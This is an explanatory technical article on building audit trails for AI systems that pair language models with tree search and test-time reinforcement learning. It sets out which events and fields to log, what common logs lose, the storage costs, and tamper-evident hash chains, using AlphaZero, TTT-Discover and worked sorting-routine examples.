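# Audit trails and attribution for systems that combine search, language models and reinforcement learning

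## How a system of search, language model and learning reaches a decision

Some AI systems repeat a cycle in which a language model writes candidate solutions to a problem, an evaluator scores each one, and a search procedure picks which to develop further. Some of these systems also use reinforcement learning, which updates the model while the system is still working on the problem by training it on the scores of earlier attempts. The design descends from game-playing programs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that combined a neural network with a tree search and trained the network on games it played against itself. Researchers have since put language models into similar loops and applied them to mathematical bounds, program code and biological data.

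Anyone who wants to check such a result afterwards needs an audit trail. This is a record of the run's events in order, with the versions and settings used, in a form that someone other than the operator can check. Logging a model's answers is not enough, because the result depends on several parts of the system, and the model that wrote the winning solution may differ from the one that started the run.

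### The five components

Systems of this kind have five components, which are parts that an engineer can replace or switch off on their own. The proposer is the language model that generates candidates. The evaluator scores them; it may be a test suite, a program that measures running time, a learned value model or a second language model acting as judge. The search rule is the fixed procedure that picks which candidate the proposer will build on next. The learning update changes the proposer's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Final selection picks the output from what the run has produced.

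In a hypothetical case, an engineer wants a faster version of a sorting routine. The proposer reads the current version and writes a new one. The evaluator runs it, checks that it sorts correctly and scores its speed from 0 to 1. The search rule compares the new version with the earlier ones and picks which one the proposer will read next. After a batch of attempts, the learning update adjusts the weights. When the budget runs out, final selection returns the fastest correct version.

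An auditor has to identify a system's components before asking what each one did, because published work divides these systems in different ways. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) divides them into a language model, an evaluator and a "harness", meaning the rules that pick which earlier programs to expand. A few designs do not fit this division. In the system of *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), one model outputs both the earlier attempt to build on and the hypothesis to test, so nobody can switch off the search rule without also changing the proposer. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) splits the proposer into a small model that writes guidance and learns during the run, and a larger frozen model that carries out the guidance.

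### The selection formula

Many of these systems use a search rule that goes by the name of PUCT, for "predictor upper confidence bound applied to trees". *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) traces it to work by Rosin in 2011, which the AlphaGo team later refined. The rule gives every candidate a score and picks the highest:

score = Q + c · P · √(1+T) / (1+n)

Q is the candidate's value, meaning how good the results have been so far when the search built on it. P is the selection weight, an advance estimate of how promising the candidate is. The visit count n is the number of times the search has expanded the candidate or any of its descendants, and T is the total number of expansions in the search. The exploration coefficient c sets the weight of the second half of the formula relative to Q.

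That second half is a bonus for candidates the search has rarely expanded. A candidate gets the full bonus at n = 0 and a tenth of it after nine expansions. The factor √(1+T) grows slowly as the search goes on, so the search can return to a candidate it passed over early. P scales the bonus, so a candidate with half the selection weight gets half the bonus after the same number of expansions.

Implementations of the formula vary. AlphaZero uses the number of visits to the current position under the square root instead of 1+T, and in the version given in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, c rises with the number of visits. The formula has no deep derivation. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) calls it handcrafted, but also proves that the visit counts it produces closely track the solution of a well-defined optimisation problem.

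### AlphaZero: the network's probability steers the search

AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero, plays chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The rules of the game supply every legal move, so no component has to write candidates. The network's probability for a move, its model prior, serves as P.

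Trudeau and Bowling (2023) describe one pass of the search in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest PUCT score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches a move it has not yet tried. It adds the resulting position to the tree, and the network evaluates that position once. The program then includes the estimate in the average Q of every move along the path. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 such passes for each move during its three-day training run.

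When the passes are over, the program plays the most visited move. The classic version of tree search described in *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) instead returns the move with the highest average result. The two rules can pick different moves, for instance when a move discovered late in the search has a high average but few visits, so the move played is not enough to tell which rule the program used. During training, AlphaZero also picks its first moves of each game at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts.

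Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger than its network alone. Silver and colleagues measured an Elo rating of 3,055 when the network always played its most probable move without any search, and 5,185 with search. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

Learning closes the loop. After each game of self-play, training minimises

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

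where z is the result of the game and v the network's forecast of it, π is the distribution of visits that the search produced and p the network's own move probabilities. The last term keeps the weights θ small; its c is a separate constant from the one in PUCT. The middle term pulls the network's probabilities towards the visit counts. The model prior in today's search therefore already contains the outcome of earlier searches, and a statement such as "the prior favoured this move and the search confirmed it" may describe one source of evidence twice.

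### TTT-Discover: the model learns while it searches

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., January 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which applies the loop to a single hard problem, such as tightening a mathematical bound or speeding up a piece of GPU code. The aim is one excellent solution, and the trained model is only a means to it.

Line 1 takes the problem description and a language model with initial weights θ₀ as input. Line 2 derives two functions from the description. The reward function R scores a solution, and the transition function T turns the model's text into a solution by extracting the code and, for mathematical problems, running it. (The paper also uses T for the count of expansions in PUCT.) Line 3 creates a buffer of earlier attempts, which at first holds only an empty solution and its score.

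Line 4 begins the loop over attempts. In line 5 the search rule picks a starting solution from the buffer, along with some context from earlier attempts if the design calls for it. In line 6 the model, using its current weights, writes its reasoning and code. Line 7 turns this text into a new solution, line 8 scores it, and line 9 adds the whole attempt to the buffer. Line 10 updates the weights for the next pass, and line 11 ends the loop. Line 12 returns the solution with the highest reward from the entire run. The comment beside line 12 makes clear that this is the new solution that earned the reward, but the printed symbol refers to the solution from which that attempt started, so code that follows the pseudocode literally would return the wrong one.

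The update in line 10 differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which raises the average reward, by giving the best attempts far more weight than the rest. TTT-Discover weights each attempt by e^(βR), divided by the average of e^(βR) over attempts from the same starting point. It chooses a new β for each starting point so that the weights are a fixed distance of ln 2 from equal weights, the same distance as if all the weight were spread evenly over half the attempts. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from θ₀.

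The pseudocode shows one attempt per update, but the experiments used a batch of 512 attempts for each update. Each batch had eight groups of 64 attempts, and the attempts within a group shared a starting solution. All 512 attempts in a batch came from the same model weights. Each run had 50 updates, for a total of 25,600 attempts.

The sorting routine shows how the search rule works, using invented numbers. For brevity, the system keeps only the best new version from each expansion. It began with two versions, A (reward 0.50) and B (0.40). It expanded A and got C (0.60), then expanded C and got D (0.51). After these two expansions, T = 2, and c = 1.

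| Version | Reward | Q | P | n | Score by the formula above | Score with the range factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.715 | 0.623 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.573 | 0.435 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.856 | 0.579 |
| D | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.030 | 0.614 |

In TTT-Discover, Q is the best reward among a solution's direct children, or its own reward if the search has never expanded it. A therefore has a Q of 0.60, the reward of its child C. A has two visits because expanding C also counts as a visit to its ancestor A. Under the formula in the paper's main text, the system expands D next, although C has the highest reward.

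The last column uses the formula from the same paper's appendix, which also multiplies the bonus by the range between the highest and lowest reward in the archive, here 0.20. With that factor, the system expands A. The paper's two formulas thus lead to different decisions on the same data, and only the code that ran can show which one applied. Rebuilt versions may differ further. Gupta and colleagues, who reconstructed the search part of TTT-Discover step by step, take Q from the whole subtree below a solution, while the original uses only direct children.

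### Two meanings of "prior"

None of the numbers in that table is a probability from the language model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call P a prior, but they compute it from each solution's rank in the archive. With four solutions, the best gets 4/10, the next 3/10, then 2/10 and 1/10. They justify this by the intuition that a fast program is more likely than a slow one to lead to an even faster one.

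This can mislead auditors. Someone who knows AlphaZero and finds "prior = 0.3" beside version D in a log will conclude that the model gave D a probability of 30 per cent, when in fact the number reflects D's second place in the evaluator's ranking. That mistake attributes the evaluator's ranking to the model. In TTT-Discover, both Q and P derive from the evaluator's rewards, so a faulty score distorts the choice through both terms, and inspecting the model's probabilities will not reveal the fault. Those probabilities affect the choice only by determining which solutions are proposed for the rule to rank. Even the penalty for drifting from θ₀, which uses the model's probabilities, works by changing later proposals.

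The use of a language model does not determine what P means. *Policy of Thoughts* (Jiao, Xian and colleagues, 2026) also runs PUCT with a language model that learns during the search, on programming problems, and there P is the model's own probability under its current weights. The same is true of the earlier theorem prover in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), whose formula labels the term "model prior". AlphaZero also uses the model prior, but during self-play it mixes random noise into the probabilities at the current position, so the selection weight there is partly random.

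| | AlphaZero | TTT-Discover | Policy of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule chooses among | legal moves | earlier solutions in an archive | candidate programs in a tree |
| P | network's probability, with noise in self-play | rank by reward | model's probability under current weights |
| Q | average of the network's estimates | best reward among direct children | average reward from unit tests |
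| Output | most visited move | solution with the highest reward | first program to pass every test, or else a new one from the updated model |
| Weights change | during training by self-play | after every batch of 512 attempts | within each problem |

The output row needs as much care as the row for P, because the final program may be one that the search never scored. If no program passes every test, Policy of Thoughts has the updated model write a new one.

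### Three timescales

A cause can act within one choice, across a run, or in training that took place before the run began.

The weights do not change during a single choice. The choice depends on the state of the search at that moment: the values of Q, P and n, the number of passes allowed, any random noise and, when the proposer generates text, the randomness of sampling. In the sorting example, the presence or absence of the range factor determines the choice between A and D at this stage.

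During a run, the archive fills, which changes what the search rule can pick. In a system that learns, the model's weights change too. An attempt in TTT-Discover's fortieth batch comes from a model that has already gone through 39 updates on a total of 19,968 earlier attempts. *CURIO* (2026) distinguishes systems that update their model during the run, such as TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve, from SimpleTES, which searches with a frozen one. This difference affects how well an operator can correct an evaluator's mistake. Suppose the evaluator gives a broken sorting routine a score of 0.95. With a frozen model, the operator can remove most of the damage by deleting the routine and everything descended from it. With a learning model, the update may already have made similar routines more probable, and deleting archive entries does not reverse that.

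Earlier training supplies the model's starting point, which for TTT-Discover is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The operator of a run cannot log how OpenAI trained it. The penalty for drifting from this starting model, θ₀, keeps it relevant up to the last update. When a fully trained AlphaZero plays a match, by contrast, all the learning has already happened, over 700,000 training steps, and each choice combines fixed weights with a fresh search. The question "did learning cause this?" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies which learning and when it happened.

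Training can also move the boundary between timescales. In *Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025) distinguish models with an explicit search around them from models that reason entirely within their weights, and note that training can turn the first kind into the second. What used to happen within one choice then becomes part of earlier training, leaving no search tree to record. Policy of Thoughts creates a related difficulty on a smaller scale, because it discards the weights it learned on a problem once the problem is over. Unless the operator stores a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment, the model that wrote the answer no longer exists.

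### Trace, attribution and explanation

These three words often stand in for one another, although they name different things and call for different evidence.

A trace records the events of one run in order: which candidate the search picked, what the model wrote, what score the output got, and when the weights changed. The archive that the search works from is a poor substitute for a trace. TTT-Discover keeps only the two best children of each solution it expands, so at most 800 of 25,600 attempts enter the archive. An archive usually preserves the winner's lineage, the chain of parents from the final result back to the start, but that lineage leaves out every failed attempt, including those that shaped the weights.

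An attribution states how far a result depended on a component, relative to a stated alternative. A trace alone cannot supply it, because a trace records what happened, and an attribution also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' work on TriMul, a matrix operation on graphics processors, the full system produced a program that ran in about 1,203 microseconds, while the best program from the same search without learning updates took about 2,061. The difference can be attributed to learning, relative to that alternative and on that task. The figure would change if the learning update were replaced with something else.

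An explanation gives the reason for a result in terms that let a person predict other cases. For example, the organisers of the competition that the TriMul task came from wrote that the operation spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, and that the winning program merges many small steps so that less data has to move. An engineer can use that explanation to judge whether the program would stay fast on other hardware, without seeing a trace or an ablation. But it doesn't explain why the model came to write merged steps in that batch and from that parent.

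## What the audit trail has to record

Suppose that after the made-up run on the sorting routine, an engineer asks why the winning version does not use radix sort, which orders numbers digit by digit instead of comparing them with one another. The archive contains no version with radix sort, and there are at least four possible reasons. The proposer may never have written one. It may have started one and hit the token limit halfway through the code. It may have written a complete version that crashed because the test machine lacked a library, so the evaluator scored it 0. Or it may have written a correct, fast version that was discarded because another from the same expansion was slightly faster, and this system keeps only the best new version from each expansion.

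Each history needs a different repair (a new prompt, a higher limit, a fixed test machine or a larger archive), so an audit trail has to record enough to tell the histories apart. An auditor will generally want to know what the system considered, what it rejected, what it never proposed, which weights it was using at each moment, and why the search stopped.

Of these, the options the system never proposed are the hardest to establish. A chess program can list every legal move, so an auditor can see which ones the search left untried, but no such list exists for a language model. A complete log of outputs can confirm that the model never wrote a radix sort, but not how likely it was to write one. If the operator kept the checkpoint, an auditor can later run a radix-sort program through it and compute the probability the model gave to that text. This probability is tiny for any particular program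 several hundred tokens long, and it leaves out the many other ways the model could have written the same method. It is therefore most useful in comparisons, for example between two checkpoints on the same text.

### The fields

The table lists the fields for each type of event. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset assembled from 121 runs. The EvoTrace schema covers many of the same fields but has no record type for weight updates.

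| Event | Field | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Code version | Which selection formula was running? |
| | Settings, including token and time limits | Did a limit end an attempt that would otherwise have scored? |
| | Problem description and starting solutions | How much of the result did the run inherit? |
| | Random seeds | Can anyone recreate the random starting points? |
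| | Budget and reason for stopping | Did the search finish, run out of budget or crash? |
| | Human interventions | Did an idea come from a person? |
| Model call | Exact prompt | Which earlier attempts could the model see? |
| | Full output and how it ended | Was the answer bad or merely unfinished? |
| | Checkpoint | Which weights wrote it? |
| | Sampling settings | Did a high temperature make odd outputs more likely? |
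| | Probability of each token, with inserted tokens marked | How likely was this output, and which words did the model not choose? |
| Search step | All candidates, including excluded ones | What did the search pass over, and what could it not pick? |
| | Q, P and n for each, with T and c | Why did this candidate score highest? |
| | The score as the program computed it | Does the documented formula match the code? |
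| | Added noise and random picks | Did chance overrule the formula? |
| | Tie-breaking rule | Why this one of two equal candidates? |
| | Position in the order of events | Which results were in when the search chose? |
| Evaluation | The solution exactly as scored | What earned the score? |
| | Raw output and error messages | Does a zero mean a wrong answer, a crash or a timeout? |
| | Evaluator version, test inputs and hardware | Are two scores comparable? |
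| Update | Attempts used, with all their rewards | What did the model learn from? |
| | Objective and the weight of each attempt | How hard did each attempt push? |
| | Weights before and after | What did the update change? |
| Final selection | Rule and pool of candidates | Why is the output not simply the top scorer? |
| | Runners-up and their measurements | How close was the decision? |

Even a setting that seems minor, such as the time limit, can affect the result. For the mathematical problems, Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit the running time of the model's code to 10 minutes in the main text, but to as much as 1,100 seconds in the appendix. A program that needs 15 minutes earns nothing under the first limit but may earn a full reward under the second. The logger should copy each setting from the running system, since a configuration file or write-up can be out of date.

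Starting solutions matter even more for how much credit a run deserves. TTT-Discover would have placed first in two past programming contests. Its run on a geometry problem about fishing nets began with an earlier AI system's program that would have come fifth, while its run on a scheduling problem started from scratch. The final programs don't show this difference. Where the starting points are random, the seed allows someone to recreate them. For a combinatorial problem posed by Erdős, each run started from constructions of 40 to 100 values, randomly perturbed around 0.5.

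People can also contribute ideas during a run. Yuksekgonul and colleagues state that they never intervened in the optimisation. They contrast this with a project that used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's search system with a frozen model, where the researchers suggested techniques to try. An outsider can check such a statement only against a log of human edits, and an empty log is good evidence only if nobody could change a prompt without the change being logged.

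#### Model calls

An output can include text that the model did not choose. In most of the TTT-Discover experiments, the prompt and the model's reasoning are limited to a combined 26,000 tokens. When an attempt reaches that limit, the system inserts a first-person statement that the model has run out of thinking tokens and must now send its final message. Unless the log marks those tokens as inserted, an auditor will read them as the model's decision to stop thinking. Their probabilities would also distort any estimate of how likely the whole output was.

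The audit trail of a system that learns should record two probabilities for each token, one from the software that generates text and one from the software that trains the model. These are often separate programs, and they can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token under the same weights. TTT-Discover corrects for this mismatch by multiplying each contribution to the update by a ratio of the two probabilities. An auditor needs both to work out how much this correction raised or lowered an attempt's influence.

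#### Search steps

A solution's score does not always explain why it was picked. When TTT-Discover picks one of the eight starting solutions for a batch, it excludes that solution's ancestors and descendants from the rest of the batch. Under the main-text formula, the four sorting versions scored 1.030 (D), 0.856 (C), 0.715 (A) and 0.573 (B). D descends from C, and C from A, so picking D excludes C and A. The second pick is therefore B, which has the lowest score, and an auditor who had only the scores would reasonably suspect a bug.

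The order in which tied solutions are sorted can also change their scores. TTT-Discover bases P on rank, and two solutions with the same reward still get different ranks. If B's reward had been 0.51, the same as D's, the sorting order would have given one of them a P of 0.3 and the other 0.2, and their scores would have been 1.030 and 0.856.

The log also needs every number that the search rule uses, and some rules use more than Q, P and n. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, built a program that explains a game-playing search using the search's own statistics. In one position from Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the search chose a move with an estimated 54.91 per cent chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates. A log of win estimates alone would make this choice look like a mistake. According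 to the generated explanation, the "all moves as first" score also influenced the choice. This score averages results over all the simulated games in which a move occurs at any later point, and it was slightly higher for the chosen move than for the best alternative.

#### Evaluations, updates and the final choice

In TTT-Discover, a reward of 0 can mean that a construction broke a mathematical constraint, that a program gave wrong answers or that it ran out of time. Only the raw output distinguishes these cases. The audit trail should also record the hardware. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed programs for one task on three AMD machines with the same type of chip, a different program was fastest on each. On another task, the full system's best time was about 1,203 microseconds on their own evaluator and about 1,161 on the official leaderboard, a difference of more than 3 per cent on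 the same type of chip.

On the mathematical problems, the model writes code, and the evaluator scores the list of numbers that the code produces. The best code for the Erdős problem used random hill climbing and simulated annealing, which both rely on random draws, so running it again may produce a different list and a different bound. The log therefore has to include the list itself, not just the code.

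For each update, the audit trail has to record the reward of every attempt, including the failed ones. TTT-Discover uses all 64 rewards in a group to calculate β, so an auditor needs all of them to recompute β and the weight of each attempt.

The final choice may involve steps that the algorithm's pseudocode leaves out. For the TriMul task on Nvidia's H100 chip, TTT-Discover took the 20 programs with the best scores from the whole run, timed each three more times and submitted the one with the lowest average. This is a sensible precaution against a lucky timing, but the submitted program may not be the one that earned the highest reward. The audit trail therefore has to include the 60 extra measurements, which are the only evidence of why that program was chosen. For other chips, TTT-Discover added 20 randomly chosen correct programs from every ten training steps to the pool, so the audit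 trail also has to record which programs were drawn.

### What logs commonly lose

#### Rejected candidates

Many systems log only what they keep. The EvoTrace dataset covers four search frameworks, but only GEPA's records include rejected programs, which make up 1,708 of its 2,137 programs. ShinkaEvolve, one of the other three, is designed to reject programs that are too similar to earlier ones, so it probably rejected some that never reached the log. Acceptance rates computed from these records would be 20 per cent for GEPA and 100 per cent for the other three, and would be useless for comparing the frameworks.

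An audit trail that keeps only the best program's lineage omits most of the search. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, each run typically produced about 100 programs. The chain from the best program back to the start had a median length of 4 on programming contests and 6 on mathematical problems. The omission matters more in a learning system such as TTT-Discover, because its updates also use the attempts that the archive drops.

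#### Truncated outputs

A response that hits the token limit often contains no usable code, and in a log of scores it looks the same as a bad idea. This affected one of the comparisons in the TTT-Discover experiments, against OpenEvolve, an open-source search system with a frozen model. Both systems had the same budget and the same limit of 32,768 tokens for prompt and answer together. OpenEvolve's prompts grow very long, so many of its responses were cut off. The TTT-Discover paper reports this problem. Without that disclosure, or a one-byte field in the log recording how each response ended, a reader would have attributed the whole difference to the quality of the search.

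#### Merged nodes and cached scores

In chess, different orders of moves can lead to the same position. An ordinary search tree stores that position several times. The method in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* merges the copies into one node with several parents. Merging reduces memory use by 30 to 70 per cent, depending on the position, but it complicates the audit trail in two ways.

A move has two visit counts: how often the search played it from this parent, and how often the search reached the resulting position from any parent. The second is at least as large as the first. If the log has only one "visits" column, a reader can't tell which count went into the formula.

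Second, some visits don't call the neural network. If the value stored with the move differs from the value of the shared position by more than 0.01, the search stops there and passes a computed correction back up the path. An auditor who tries to match each visit to a network evaluation will find evaluations missing, even though nobody has deleted anything.

A similar problem arises in systems that write programs and cache their scores. Suppose the proposer writes the same sorting routine twice, and the second time the evaluator returns the stored score of 0.60 without running the routine. If the log omits the cache hit, it appears to contain two independent measurements of 0.60. The second entry should record the cache hit and point to the original evaluation.

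#### Overwritten statistics

Search programs overwrite their statistics as they run. At the end of a TTT-Discover run, the archive holds only the final values of Q and n, which may differ greatly from the values that led to a choice in the third batch.

The final values can also mislead. The graph search for chess assigns Q = −1 to a move it has never tried, which is also the value of a guaranteed loss. When it proves that a move loses, it sets the move's Q to minus infinity and its prior, P, to 0. Someone who reads the tree afterwards will think the network gave the move a prior of 0, when the prior may have been high before the proof overwrote it. The log should keep the model's original prior in a field that the search cannot overwrite, and mark whether each Q is a default, an estimate or a proven result.

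Even c can change during a search. In the same program, it equals 2.5 plus log((N + 19,653)/19,652), where N is the number of visits to the position, so it rises from 2.54 after 800 visits to about 4.31 after 100,000. If the audit trail recorded c only at the start of a long search, later scores calculated from that value would be wrong.

The search statistics behind a decision may also predate it. Kowalski and colleagues show a Connect Four position in which the program ran 0 search iterations but played a move with 64 recorded visits. Those visits must have come from its search on earlier turns, which had already proved that the move would win. If each turn's log starts empty, it won't show where the visits came from, and "0 iterations" will look like a failure even though there was nothing left to search.

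#### The order of parallel workers

Large runs use many workers at once, and each choice depends on which results have already arrived. Game programs also use virtual loss, which temporarily lowers a path's score while one worker evaluates it, so that other workers look elsewhere. Suppose the sorting system did this instead of excluding relatives, with an invented penalty of 0.2. One worker takes D, whose score drops from 1.030 to 0.830, and the next worker takes C at 0.856. The penalty disappears when the first worker finishes, and the remaining figures make it look as if the second worker chose the worse candidate.

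Clock times from different machines are too imprecise to settle such cases. It works better to have the process that manages the archive number every event, and to record with each choice the number of the last result used in making it. TTT-Discover needs less of this ordering information than most systems because it completes all 512 attempts in a batch before updating the weights.

Numbered events also let an auditor recover overwritten statistics. If the log contains every choice and result in order, the auditor can recalculate Q, n and T for any moment. Saving the figures that the program used is still worthwhile, because if they differ from the recalculated ones, the program did not follow the documented rule.

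### How much storage this takes

A TTT-Discover run, with its 25,600 attempts, offers a convenient size for an estimate. (A caption in the paper misprints this number as 256,000, which would inflate every figure below tenfold.) Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume an average of 16,000 generated tokens per attempt when they estimate the cost of a run, which gives

25,600 × 16,000 = 409.6 million tokens.

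With 4 bytes for each token's number in the vocabulary and 4 for its probability, this comes to about 3.3 GB, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. The prompts add only about 5 MB, because the 64 attempts in a group share one prompt, so there are just 400 different prompts, averaging 3,000 tokens each.

The full distribution is another matter. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token it could have written next. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the vocabulary at 201,088 tokens, and *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the same number. At 2 bytes an entry:

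409.6 million × 201,088 × 2 bytes ≈ 165 TB.

That is about 50,000 times the size of the simple log. A run costs around $500 by the researchers' estimate. At an assumed storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, the full distributions would cost about $3,300 a month to store, and the simple log would cost 7 cents. Both costs would recur every month through a legal retention period of several years.

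Between the two extremes there are several useful levels. The sizes below are estimates for one run.

| What to keep | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Every candidate's Q, P, n and score at each of the 400 choices | 6 MB |
| Error messages, at an assumed 2 KB per attempt | 50 MB |
| Training software's probability for each token | 1.6 GB |
| Generated tokens with their probabilities | 3.3 GB |
| Scored number lists on a mathematical problem | up to 6 GB |
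| The 20 most probable tokens at each position | 66 GB |
| Weight changes after each of the 50 updates | 190 GB |
| Full distribution at each position | 165 TB |

The search record is the most useful for its size. Six megabytes are enough to check why the system picked each of its 400 starting points, because the archive never grows beyond about 800 solutions plus the initial ones. Tree searches in games produce more data, since one move can involve 1,600 passes with hundreds of legal moves at each level. For those searches, it makes sense to store each network output once, along with the path of every pass, and to rebuild the statistics from those.

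The number lists can take up a lot of storage. The record-setting construction for one inequality has 30,000 values, or 240 KB at 8 bytes each. Most lists will be shorter, but if every attempt produced one that long, the total would be 6.1 GB, nearly twice the size of the token log.

The storage needed for weights depends on the training method. A complete copy of gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, takes 234 GB, so 50 copies would take almost 12 TB. TTT-Discover avoids storing full copies by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each large matrix it adapts. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, at the rank of 32 that TTT-Discover uses, the thin pair has 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million, or 1.6 per cent. If that ratio held for the whole model, one set of changes would take 3.7 GB and 50 sets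 about 190 GB, plus a single copy of the original weights. The true figure could be well above or below this, depending on which matrices the training adapts.

Those sets are enough to run the model as it was at any step, but repeating an update also requires the two running averages that Adam, the training method, keeps for every trained number. A checkpoint that includes them is at least three times as large. One compromise is to save the averages after every tenth update. Anyone who wants to repeat update 37 then has to start from the state after update 30 and redo updates 31 to 36 first.

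There is little reason to keep the full distributions if the weights are saved. An auditor can load the right checkpoint, feed the recorded tokens through it and compute the distribution at any position. The distributions for one attempt of average length take up 6.4 GB, which is manageable for the handful of attempts in the winner's lineage. The main reason to recompute them rather than record them is that nobody knows during the run which attempts will be in that lineage. The recomputed probabilities may differ slightly from the originals, for the same reason that the generating and training software disagree. The auditor can check them against the recorded probability of each generated token. If the two are close throughout the attempt, the reconstruction is probably sound.

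This reasoning fails when the operator cannot keep the weights, as with a commercial model that runs on the provider's servers and may be withdrawn. If the provider supplies the 20 most probable tokens at each position, they are worth storing, even at 66 GB, because nobody will be able to recover them once the model is gone. Much of that space goes to positions where one token was almost certain, such as the closing bracket of a function call. Storing alternatives only where the chosen token had a probability below 0.9 would reduce the total to about 7 GB if one position in ten qualified.

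Smaller systems hardly face a trade-off. A typical run in EvoTrace used about 1.7 million prompt tokens and 535,000 generated tokens, which take up 18 MB at 8 bytes per token. All 121 runs used 355 million tokens, fewer than one TTT-Discover run generates. At that scale, keeping only scores and winners saves a few megabytes, but the operator can then no longer answer most of the questions in the field table.

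## Keeping the record intact, and what laws and standards require

An operator who stores the whole record can also rewrite it. In the made-up run on the sorting routine, version C scored 0.60. Someone who wanted the run to look better could change that score to 0.95 in the log, and an ordinary text file would show no sign of the edit.

### Hash chains

A hash is a short number computed from a piece of data so that changing the data almost always changes the number. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from both its own data and the previous entry's hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256. The table below uses a toy function that can be checked by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the score in hundredths, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The first entry uses 1 as the previous hash.

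| Entry | Score | Hash | Score after tampering | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: version A | 0.50 | 81 | 0.50 | 81 |
| 2: version C | 0.60 | 577 | 0.95 | 612 |
| 3: version D | 0.51 | 989 | 0.51 | 80 |

If the operator changes only the score, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 612 for entry 2, where the log has 577. If the operator also replaces 577 with 612, the mismatch moves to entry 3. Every later hash depends on entry 2, so the operator has to recompute all of them. A computer can do that in seconds even for a long log, and the new chain has no mismatch.

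The auditor can catch this only by holding a hash that the operator cannot change. Someone who received the hash 989 on the day of the run will notice that entry 3 now has 80. The hash also has to be recent, because it protects only the entries up to that point. An auditor whose latest hash is 81 cannot detect the change to entry 2.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built such a system for AI agents that use software tools and measured what it costs. Each record contains a hash of the event's content, and the content is stored separately. After every 100 events, the recorder hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The operator can prove that an event belongs to a batch by showing seven hashes instead of the other 99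 events. The recorder links each root to the previous one and posts the result to a public blockchain, where the operator cannot replace it. This last step is called anchoring.

Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions.

| Tampering | Detected by hash chain alone | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
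| Swap two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second, rewritten history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one of the ten positions, the last event in the log, because no later hash depended on it, so the 90 per cent is not a general detection rate. The bottom row matters most to an auditor who doubts the operator's honesty, because a rewritten history passes every internal check and only the anchored root exposes it.

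Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and the full system took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. According to these measurements, the full system added about 27 microseconds, although the abstract gives the total, about 48, as the added time. Roughly one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because the recorder was preparing an anchor. At assumed fees, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of it.

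A run of TTT-Discover would produce about 51,650 events, counting a model call and an evaluation for each of the 25,600 attempts, plus 400 search choices and 50 updates. At the measured rates, recording them would take 26 MB of storage and about 18 seconds, most of that time spent preparing anchors. Anchoring them would cost about $1.20 on the cheaper network. The content must also be hashed, which at an assumed 500 MB per second would take about 7 seconds for the token log and just over six minutes for the estimated 190 GB of weight changes. The run itself costs around $500, so expense is not a serious objection to keeping these records.

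The evidence for the blockchain itself is weaker, because most of the tests used synthetic events and none compared anchoring on a blockchain with other ways of storing a hash externally. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be simpler when both sides already trust it. For many research runs, emailing the latest hash to the auditor after each of the 50 updates would be enough. In systems that search over programs, the evaluator runs model-written code, which should have no write access to the log.

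### Recording human decisions

A chain protects every entry in it, including records of people's decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logging these decisions alongside technical events. Each approval, waiver of a normal control or formal statement, such as one about a dataset's licence, gets an entry that lists the person responsible, the reason, the scope and any conditions. In the sorting run, such an entry might show that an engineer let the search continue after the evaluator began crashing on long lists.

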